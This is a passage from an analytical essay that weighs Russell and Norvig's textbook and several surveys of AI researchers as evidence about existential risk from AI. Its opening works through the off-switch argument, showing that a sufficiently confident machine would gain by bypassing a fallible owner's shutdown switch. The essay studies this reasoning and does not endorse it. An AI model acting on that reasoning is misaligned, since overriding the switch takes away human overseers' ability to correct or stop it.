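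- **Act at once**, without giving her a chance to intervene. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer:** propose the action and leave her in charge of the switch. She knows whether the action is good or bad, so she allows it in the first case and switches the machine off in the second. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring wins because the owner's hand on the switch turns a loss of 20 into a loss of nothing.

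The general proof uses U for the action's value to the owner. Deferring gives her U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never less than either U or 0. So, on average, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both only if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. A machine unsure only whether the action was worth +10 or +2 would gain nothing by deferring.

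The example assumes that asking costs nothing, that there is a single owner with consistent preferences, and that she never makes a mistake. The last assumption matters most. Suppose that, whichever case she is in, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, sometimes stopping good actions and sometimes allowing bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e, and it remains the best option as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. That is generous. But the margin shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good:

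| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an owner who is never wrong | Owner's error rate above which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine that is 99% confident expects to do better by ignoring an owner who makes mistakes more than 2% of the time. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10, as one with a fixed objective would be, has a reason to bypass the switch if there is any chance she will press it by mistake. If she makes mistakes 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. This is a formal version of the paperclip machine's reason for resisting shutdown.

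A machine that overrides a mistaken owner does no harm if its confidence is justified. The danger comes from a machine that is confident and wrong, and the result does not protect against that. It also assumes that the machine has the owner's interests as its goal, which takes work to achieve. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that people's choices depend on their preferences through a very complex mental process that is hard to work backwards from, and that people may not have consistent preferences, either individually or as a group.

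Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, so none of this depends on Russell and Norvig's eminence. The theorem is true whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 90%. It shows that they have done real work on controlling AI, which is relevant to how well informed their opinion is, but not how great they think the risk is.

### What the authors leave open

Russell and Norvig give neither a probability of catastrophe nor a date by which superhuman AI will arrive, either in the three and a half pages of the third edition or in the opening argument of the fourth. Russell has been cautious about dates elsewhere. In the abstract of an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he calls the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI "much harder to predict" than the next decade of ordinary progress.

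Russell and Norvig don't claim that the field agrees with them. They say that concern has become more widespread, but the public figures they name are Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk, none of whom is an AI researcher. They also call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research to date has followed the standard model, and almost all the technical material in their own book therefore follows it too.

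The main text of the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* is more than a thousand pages long, and most of it teaches students how to build the kind of machine that the first chapter calls inadequate. Going by the table of contents, the section on the risks and benefits of AI takes up about three pages. The section on unknown preferences, which covers the off switch, has about four, and another three cover ways for machines to learn what people want by watching them. A longer section on the ethics of AI comes near the end.

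The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* appears to be the latest. Pearson was still selling it in May 2026, including a Global Edition (2024). The original fourth edition came out in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so its discussion of risk was not influenced by the systems that have since changed many people's minds in both directions.

### What a textbook normally certifies

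A passage in a standard textbook impresses people because textbooks usually contain what experts in the field accept. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that textbooks in a mature science set out the theories that practitioners already accept, along with their most successful applications. Students mostly take these theories on the authority of their teachers and textbooks. When a revolution replaces the theories, the textbooks have to be rewritten. If Kuhn is right, finding a claim in a physics textbook is good evidence that physicists agree on it.

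The sociologist Stephen Cole used textbooks in a similar way in 1983. He distinguished between a science's core, the small body of knowledge that nearly everyone in the field accepts, and its research frontier, where scientists in every field disagree. Using undergraduate textbooks as a guide to the core, he found that physics and chemistry textbooks rested mostly on old work, while sociology textbooks cited mostly recent work.

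AI's standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, covers both the field's core and its research frontier. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig say they have tried to synthesise "what is now known", which sounds like Kuhn's view of textbooks. They also say that a fifth of their citations are to works less than about seven years old, and that roughly a fifth of the material is new. The chapters on search and probability belong to the core. The discussion of Friendly AI rests on two papers from 2008, which had been out for about a year when the book went to press. By Cole's standard, those pages describe the frontier, so the textbook's authority on the core does not extend to them.

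The fourth edition fits Kuhn's account even less well. Kuhn's textbook authors write after the revolution, but Russell and Norvig are calling for one that, by their own account, has not happened. They report that almost all research still follows the standard model. Russell hoped that *Human Compatible* would help to convince AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions", which he would hardly have needed to do if they already agreed with him. The fourth edition is therefore better evidence than the third of what Russell and Norvig believe, but worse evidence of what the field believes, and people are wrong to cite it as proof that the worry is mainstream.

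Agreement between rival textbooks would be a better sign of consensus. In an edition published before 2023, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a competitor, has a section on social and ethical consequences in its closing chapter, *Retrospect and Prospect*, which opens by saying that it can only skim the surface of some of the issues. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) is a university textbook devoted to the subject, but Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, so his concern is weak evidence that AI researchers in general are worried.

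### What 1,500 universities have adopted

MIRI's post said that 1,200 universities used the textbook. *Human Compatible* gives a figure of over 1,300 in 118 countries, and *Peter Norvig* (2021), an interview by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives about 1,500. These figures reflect how many lecturers wanted a good book on search, logic, probability and machine learning.

The preface to the third edition already mentions a list of over 1,000 schools that had used the book, and most of them must have chosen it before that edition's pages on extinction could have influenced them. Lecturers would have adopted the book for its technical chapters whether the risk was serious or baseless, so the number of universities using it is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

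Adoption also doesn't mean that students read the relevant pages. Russell and Norvig say in the third edition that each of the 27 chapters needs about a week of lectures, that the whole book takes two semesters, and that a one-semester course can use selected chapters. They discuss the possible end of the human race in chapter 26, which a shorter course could leave out. Some lecturers did teach it. Koenig (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, prepared slides on section 26.3 for the University of Southern California and marked them as new ten years after the edition came out.

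In 2011, someone on LessWrong asked which chapters were worth reading for people who did not work in AI. A reply recommended reading the first two and the last two and skimming the rest. Anyone who followed this advice would have read the pages on risk but only skimmed most of the book, which 1,200 universities had adopted. The fourth edition introduces the value alignment problem in chapter 1, which a course that assigns any of the book is likely to include. Many more students have probably now read about the problem, though that doesn't mean they accept it.

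### Where the authors got the worry

If Russell and Norvig took their concern from the people who now cite them, their endorsement is weaker evidence than it seems. The third edition gives some reason to suspect this, since it relies on Yudkowsky and Omohundro for its account of Friendly AI and thanks both men in the preface for especially helpful comments. When MIRI cited the textbook as mainstream exposure for its own work, it was citing a summary of ideas from Yudkowsky, its co-founder. Someone who has heard his argument from MIRI and then finds it in the textbook learns only that two leading computer scientists thought it worth printing.

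The acknowledgements prove very little. The list that includes Yudkowsky thanks well over a hundred people, among them Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who later became a prominent sceptic about the dangers of superintelligence. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni described AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, as "a fancy calculator". Thanking Yudkowsky doesn't make the book a MIRI publication any more than thanking Etzioni makes it sceptical.

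It matters more whether Russell and Norvig tested the argument before passing it on, since an endorsement can add evidence if its author would have caught a bad argument. They describe the challenge of Friendly AI as one of "mechanism design", the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested agents produce a good result, and they talk of checks and balances. Commenters on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 LessWrong post, disagreed about why. One was fairly sure that Yudkowsky had said nothing of the kind. Another thought Russell and Norvig were just simplifying for beginners. The first replied that they had already spent five pages explaining mechanism design, so they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him.

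The text fits both possibilities, and they have opposite implications. If they misread him, they probably had not examined his argument very closely, and their endorsement of it is weak evidence. If they replaced his answer with one they liked better, they had thought about the problem for themselves.

The older history is better evidence of independence. Russell got the question "What if we succeed?" from a comic novel, and he and Norvig put it in print in 1995, thirteen years before the papers by Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The fourth edition also traces the worry to Turing in 1951 and Wiener in 1960, and Turing drew on Samuel Butler, who wrote about machines in 1863. So not all of the concern comes from MIRI. But the 1995 section didn't answer its question. How Russell later reached a worrying answer matters more for existential risk, and by then several other people were offering him one.

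### When Russell changed his mind

Russell writes that by the time of the third edition in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013, he says, he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

So when Russell wrote the third edition's pages on the end of the human race, he had probably not yet reached the view people now cite him for. The pages show that he took the possibility seriously enough to write about it, but they are poor evidence that he was convinced. He also could not have been reporting a consensus, because by his own account most of the people who worried were not AI researchers.

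Russell's position has been clear since 2013. That year he organised a panel on the impacts of AI at one of the field's main conferences, and in his slides for it, *The Future of AI*, he quoted Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. In November he gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, where he listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. He chose superintelligent AI over the others, which included universal death, immortality and a visit from aliens. He told the audience that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, there would be pandemonium, but that the response to superintelligent AI had been underwhelming.

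A change of mind can be stronger evidence than a lifelong belief. Russell had spent his career on AI and had thought about this question since before 1995 without reaching a conclusion. He then reached one that was awkward for his own field, which is some evidence that he found the reasons compelling. It would be better evidence if we knew what changed between 2010 and 2013, but in his account of those years he gives the date of the change and not the reason. If a new technical result persuaded him, his change of mind would be informative about AI. If he was persuaded by an argument already in circulation, his change of mind shows that a careful reader found that argument convincing, and other people can read it themselves.

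Russell has not claimed to speak for his colleagues. The title of his IEEE Spectrum essay shows that he knows many of them disagree with him: *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

### Norvig is a different witness

People who cite "Russell and Norvig" tend to assume that Norvig shares Russell's opinions. Norvig signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but in a November 2025 interview on an Info-Tech Research Group podcast, he sounded very different from Russell.

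In Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI Is Here*, Norvig says that he does not believe in a "hard takeoff", in which one team's model doubles in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaves everyone else behind. He expects AI to improve gradually and people to get used to it, as they got used to having the world's information in their pockets. The leading groups have stayed roughly level so far, and he thinks they will continue to. His view bears on the third edition because he and Russell quoted Good there on the intelligence explosion, the idea from which the hard takeoff developed.

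The interviewer suggested that Norvig was gently optimistic, unlike Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who has become one of the best-known people warning about AI. Norvig agreed. He thinks that the dangers are real and bad things will happen, but that the good will outweigh the bad. The dangers he dwells on are misinformation, inequality, cheap drones, and open models that might one day help someone make a pathogen. A pathogen could kill a great many people, but this danger depends on a malicious person, whereas the fourth edition describes a machine that could do harm because it has the wrong objective.

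Norvig may also understand the value alignment problem differently from Russell. In the Stanford interview he said that the field now has good methods for optimising, so the more pressing questions are what to optimise, whose interests the system serves, and whether it leaves anyone out. Someone worried about extinction could agree with all of this, and so could someone who thinks extinction is a distraction from fairness. Both could also endorse the fourth edition's statement that machines should pursue our objectives, so the two authors' agreement on that statement doesn't show that they agree about the danger.

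None of this makes Norvig inconsistent, since neither his signature nor the textbook commits him to a high probability of catastrophe. But because of his interview, the book shouldn't be counted as evidence that both authors think catastrophe is likely. Norvig also said that few people had anticipated the success of scaling up language models, and that he certainly hadn't, even though he had gone to graduate school in 1980 to work on natural language processing, the problem these models solved.

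### What the endorsement is good for

Even after all these deductions, the textbook is still some evidence. In 2010 the worry was unfashionable among AI researchers, and Russell and Norvig had nothing obvious to gain from raising it, since their book already dominated the market. They could have left the subject out or mentioned it as a curiosity from science fiction. Instead they gave it perhaps more space than the other five risks combined, and told students that the most serious scenario was one that only AI could produce. They would have been much less likely to do this if they had thought the idea was nonsense.

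Textbook authors often describe views they reject, as sceptics can point out. Russell and Norvig did so in 2003, when they quoted a philosopher who thought their field was doomed and explained why they disagreed with him. But in the third edition they responded to Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky by recommending safeguards rather than arguing against them. The sceptics' objection is even weaker against the fourth edition, where Russell and Norvig make the argument themselves.

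A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost in legitimacy for Friendly AI that he could think of. The coverage does lend legitimacy, because anyone who claims that no serious AI researcher takes the danger seriously has to explain away Russell and Norvig, who wrote the book from which serious AI researchers learned the subject. The two are not independent of each other, but that doesn't matter for answering this claim.

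The fourth edition also supports the weaker of the two remaining conclusions, that the problem deserves research. Russell and Norvig judged that the field had neglected a central question, and they are well qualified to judge this because they know better than almost anyone what AI researchers work on. Their judgment does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, because a self-driving car has the same problem.

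The book provides very little evidence about the probability of extinction. Someone who put it at one in a million because they thought only cranks believed in the risk has lost that reason, and should probably raise their estimate a lot. But a person whose estimate was already 5% because of the arguments could read all four editions without finding a reason to change it.

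## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He had collected data to support this. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people with long records of significant work in AI. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

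- Nobody said within 10 years.
- Six people (7.5%) said in 10 to 25 years.
- Fifty-four people (67.5%) said in more than 25 years.
- Twenty people (25%) said never.

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded from the last two groups that experts saw no threat.

Stuart Russell was one of the 54. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity, and had inferred from their answers that they were not worried. This inference counted Russell as unworried, although he was publicly worried. It would also have misclassified Bostrom, who thought that most experts' predicted dates for superintelligence were too early. Dafoe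 and Russell said that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change if its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

They added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That headline would also have gone too far, because the survey had no option for fellows who were unsure whether superintelligence would ever arrive. A fellow who gave it a 60% chance would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" over "never".

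Etzioni's answer, which the magazine printed below the reply, was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that scientists should assess claims about the risk of AI with data, that his article had offered some, and that time would tell. He did not defend inferring from late predicted dates that there is no threat, an inference that seems hard to defend.

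### The survey that did ask about harm

For evidence on the threat itself, Dafoe and Russell cited a survey that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, approached four groups in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) |
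| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 (10%) |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they put 18% on the worst, "extremely bad", which the question described as existential catastrophe.

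More than two thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, and people who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence have usually already decided that the subject is important. Scott Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that the most-cited authors gave "extremely bad" an average probability of only 8%. Surveying the other groups as well more than doubled the headline estimate of risk.

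Dafoe and Russell rightly relied on the most-cited authors, and reported that more than half of this group gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But that combines existential catastrophe with futures that are merely worse than having no AI, and respondents gave the second category a higher probability on average (13%, against 8%). There were also only 29 respondents, so "more than half" means about 15 people, and a single person moving from 0% to 100% would raise the average by more than three points.

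Dafoe was a research associate at the FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom and Müller did the survey, so he was not neutral, but his main point doesn't depend on neutrality. Etzioni's results and Bostrom's agree about dates, and only Bostrom's cover danger.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has since surveyed much larger groups. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they are interested in existential risk. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

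Most of the figures that people quote from these surveys come from two questions. In the outcome question, which is like Müller and Bostrom's, respondents divide 100% between five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the last of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence means machines that, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the extinction question, respondents estimate how likely it is that progress in AI will end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

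| Fielded | Replies | Risk question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (22%) | Outcome question, "extremely bad" | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Outcome question, "extremely bad" | Median 5%; 48% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction question | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%); 1,580 analysed | Extinction question | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; 51% gave at least 10%, with three versions of the question pooled |

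The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues. The 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The main source for 2023 is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats that paper's median and mean for the extinction question, which 1,321 people answered.

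Worry probably didn't double in the little more than a year between the last two rows, even though the median did. People answer questions like this in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% for a long time and then jump to 10%. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 51 say 5% and 49 say 10%, so that the median is 5%. If two of them change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The mean in the surveys rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is a better guide to how far opinion moved.

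The question covers "disempowerment" as well as extinction, so respondents should also count a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. A median of 10% is therefore not a 10% chance that everybody dies. People who quote the figure often leave out disempowerment, as MIRI's Aaron Scher did on television.

### Russell's argument, put to his colleagues

One item in these surveys bears directly on the textbook. In 2016 AI Impacts showed respondents an excerpt from an argument Russell had published online. He argued that a machine that optimises an objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values, and that people may care a great deal about what it leaves out. The survey then asked whether this pointed at an important problem. Slate Star Codex gives the answers:

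- It is not a real problem: 11%.
- It is not an important problem: 19%.
- It is a moderately important problem: 31%.
- It is an important problem: 34%.
- It is among the most important problems in the field: 5%.

Seventy percent of respondents thought the argument identified a problem of at least moderate importance. This is a much better test of agreement with Russell than the number of universities that use his book, because the respondents were shown his argument. It isn't a perfect test, since the question named Russell as the source, and some respondents may have been reluctant to reject an argument from someone who co-wrote the standard textbook.

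The next question was how valuable it would be to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI. Sixty-three per cent said it would be less valuable or much less valuable, and only about 8 per cent said more. Alexander found this puzzling, because a serious chance of machines hostile to humanity ought to be a high priority for anyone. His charitable reading was that researchers found the problem plausible but thought it was too early to work on it. An uncharitable reading is that researchers could agree with a paragraph in a survey without committing to anything.

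*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that by 2023 the share of respondents choosing one of the top two answers on the problem's importance had risen from 39% to 54%, including 13% who placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI. More respondents had come to accept Russell's argument, but they still did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others.

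### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines in terms of every task, and asks others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks.

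Surveyed AI researchers expect the full automation of occupations decades later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2061 and of full automation by about 2139. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that these dates were 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 round. In the 2024 round they were 2042 and 2098. Researchers therefore expect both sooner than they used to, but the gap in the latest round is still 56 years. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and phrasing may explain part of it.

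Alexander concluded in 2017 that it was hard to claim AI experts had a strong opinion on when machines would overtake people. That seems right. A researcher with a worked-out model of the date would give much the same answer whether asked about tasks or jobs, but the respondents seem to have formed their opinions when they were asked.

Dates such as 2047 are calculated from the responses, so they also depend partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps take judgment.

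Answers to the extinction questions are steadier, but they contain an inconsistency too. In 2023 some respondents got a narrower version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Every such catastrophe is also caused by AI, so the narrower version should get the lower number. Its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question. Mentioning loss of control presumably helped people imagine how the catastrophe would happen, which makes an outcome feel more likely. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had the same 5% median as the general question, which had no time limit.

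AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similarity of these answers as a sign that the result is robust. Everyone who finished the survey was asked both the outcome question and a version of the extinction question, and the median was at least 5% for every wording. The difference between 5% and 10% looks small next to a 56-year gap in dates, but it is still a factor of two. The errors also run in the wrong logical direction, which suggests that the second digit of any of these numbers is meaningless.

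According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics have a more basic complaint, which is that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. This complaint applies less to the outcome question, which offers good futures as well as bad ones and still gets a median of 5% for the worst. But that question may have its own bias, because a respondent who must divide 100% among five boxes is likely to put something in each, and 5% is about the smallest amount most people would bother to write.

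The 2016 medians for the five boxes illustrate how little thought may go into the answers. The medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. They add up to 80% because each was calculated separately and may come from a different person. The "median AI researcher" who assigns 5% to extinction therefore doesn't represent any one person's complete view of the future.

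Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their main concern, without first mentioning extinction. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 5% or 10%, since a person can think a disaster quite possible and still worry more about something else. It does rule out the idea that half the field is preoccupied with extinction.

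### Three ways to average

Suppose that three researchers report credences of 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 55.1/3, or about 18%. Expressed as odds, the three answers are 1 to 999, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, which multiply to 1 to 18,981. Their geometric mean is the cube root of that, about 1 to 26.7, or a probability of 3.6%.

So a journalist could truthfully report any of the three figures as the average view, and the largest is five times the smallest. Changing one answer at a time shows where each method is sensitive:

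| Credences | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 5% | 32% | 7.2% |

If an optimist answers one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean changes a lot, because in terms of odds the difference is about as large as going from 1% to 50%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

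The three researchers resemble the real respondents quite closely. In the 2024 round, about half gave less than 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean across the three versions of the question was 18.2%. If the first group averaged 2% and the people in between averaged 14% (both figures are guesses), the top quarter would have to average a little over 50% to produce that mean, and would account for three quarters of it. The mean is therefore 18% because a substantial minority gave answers far above that, while most people gave answers well below it.

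The mean is the right average for someone who thinks one of the researchers has the correct view but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks each researcher has some separate evidence and that a more confident answer, in either direction, reflects more of it. That assumption is doubtful for a respondent who answered 0.001%. The geometric mean also becomes zero if anyone answers zero, and in the 2022 survey a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%. An analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of that number would largely determine the result. The median has fewer problems, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the field is very worried.

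### Who answers

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 did not reply. Researchers who don't take the subject seriously may have been less likely to respond, in which case the respondents are more worried than the field as a whole.

Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents in the 2023 survey and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is evidence against response bias on traits that an outsider can look up, but it can't show whether worried researchers reply more often than unworried ones, because nobody knows the non-respondents' opinions.

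It is possible to work out how strong the bias would have to be. Without any assumptions, a response rate of 10% is nearly useless. If 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. But the extremes require that almost all the silent researchers think alike. A more plausible worry is that people who put the risk at 10% or more are some number of times likelier to reply than people who put it lower:

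| How much likelier the more worried are to reply | Share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Twenty times as likely | 5% |

Non-response could easily overturn the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 10% risk, but it could hardly overturn the claim that a large minority do. If researchers who see that much risk were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, which would not be surprising, a narrow majority among respondents would mean a true share of about a third. Bringing the true share down to 5% would take a twentyfold difference in response rates, which would be astonishing.

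The bias may also be in the opposite direction. The 2024 invitations went to people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks this sample underweights researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less than they used to. It is unclear whether those researchers are more worried than their academic colleagues. Seeing the systems earlier could make them more worried, but their choice to build them may suggest they are less worried.

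The response rate fell from 22% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, which makes it harder to compare rounds. If the people who dropped out were mostly uninterested, the mean could rise without anybody changing their mind. The rise between 2023 and 2024 was only two points, so this could explain all of it. The jump in the share of respondents who accept the importance of Russell's argument is harder to explain this way.

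Survey results can shift greatly depending on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an extreme example, in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, but they were also not all AI researchers, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later. Surveys that recruit through mailing lists or social media risk a milder form of this selection bias.

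None of this matters if the question is only whether the concern is crankery, since a handful of worried researchers would be enough to show that it isn't. Just under 1,500 people answered some version of the extinction question in 2024, and about 760 of them (51%) put the risk at 10% or more.

### Surveys since 2025

In March 2025 the AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published another survey in a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Most of the 475 respondents were academics. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence, and about 70% rejected the idea of halting research towards it until there was a way to control such systems fully. But 77% gave designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit a higher priority than pursuing general intelligence directly.

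Sceptics can cite the first figure, but it has the same weakness as Etzioni's question. Doubt about one route to powerful machines is little evidence of how dangerous they would be if somebody found another route. The respondents who oppose a halt may also be fairly worried, since they can think the risk is serious and still consider stopping research a bad response to it.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The 9.7% is the share of respondents, ten people, who expected the worst outcome offered. It is close to the 10% median from AI Impacts, but that median is the chance of a terrible outcome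 given by the middle respondent, who may well expect things to go fine.

The Cybernews respondents were far more worried about AI that can improve itself. When asked whether such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. "Plausible" and "major risk" are both vague, and 103 people are too few to represent the field, so these answers add only a little to what the larger surveys found.

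A third survey, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, estimated the risk of catastrophic harm rather than extinction, and people will misquote its results. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. The survey defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives a conflicting figure of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone, which cannot be more probable than catastrophic harm from AI overall.

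### Where the researchers agree

Researchers agree most firmly that AI safety research should have a higher priority. In 2016, 47% of respondents held this view. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68% support among machine-learning researchers, and AI Impacts' 2024 round found 72%. Even if supporters were three times as likely as others to answer the 2024 survey, 46% of researchers would be in favour. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and a researcher could support all of that purely to stop chatbots from making things up. These answers therefore support the claim that the value alignment problem deserves work, but they don't show that 72% of researchers want that work because they fear extinction.

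Most researchers also rank other AI risks above extinction. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which scenarios over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% chose each of engineered viruses, authoritarian control and growing inequality. Nearly half (46%) chose powerful AI with badly set goals.

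Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried about advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Etzioni could have quoted the first number and Russell the second. Hundreds of respondents held both views, which makes it hard to divide AI researchers into worried and unworried camps.

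AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When they were asked in 2024 which pace of development over the following five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the same. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

The researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. About half of the 2024 respondents put it below 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. For anyone who trusts the respondents at all, the surveys are strong evidence against putting the risk at one in a million or at 90%. They give much less guidance for choosing a figure between roughly 2% and 30%, because the result depends on which average is used and how the people who didn't reply would have answered.

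## What do signed statements and expert panels add?

A signed statement records only the people who accept it, whereas a survey can also count those who disagree, including researchers who put the risk at zero. A signature shows that someone will accept a particular sentence in public, but not how confident they are. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people the organisers asked, so 350 names might be most of them or a tenth.

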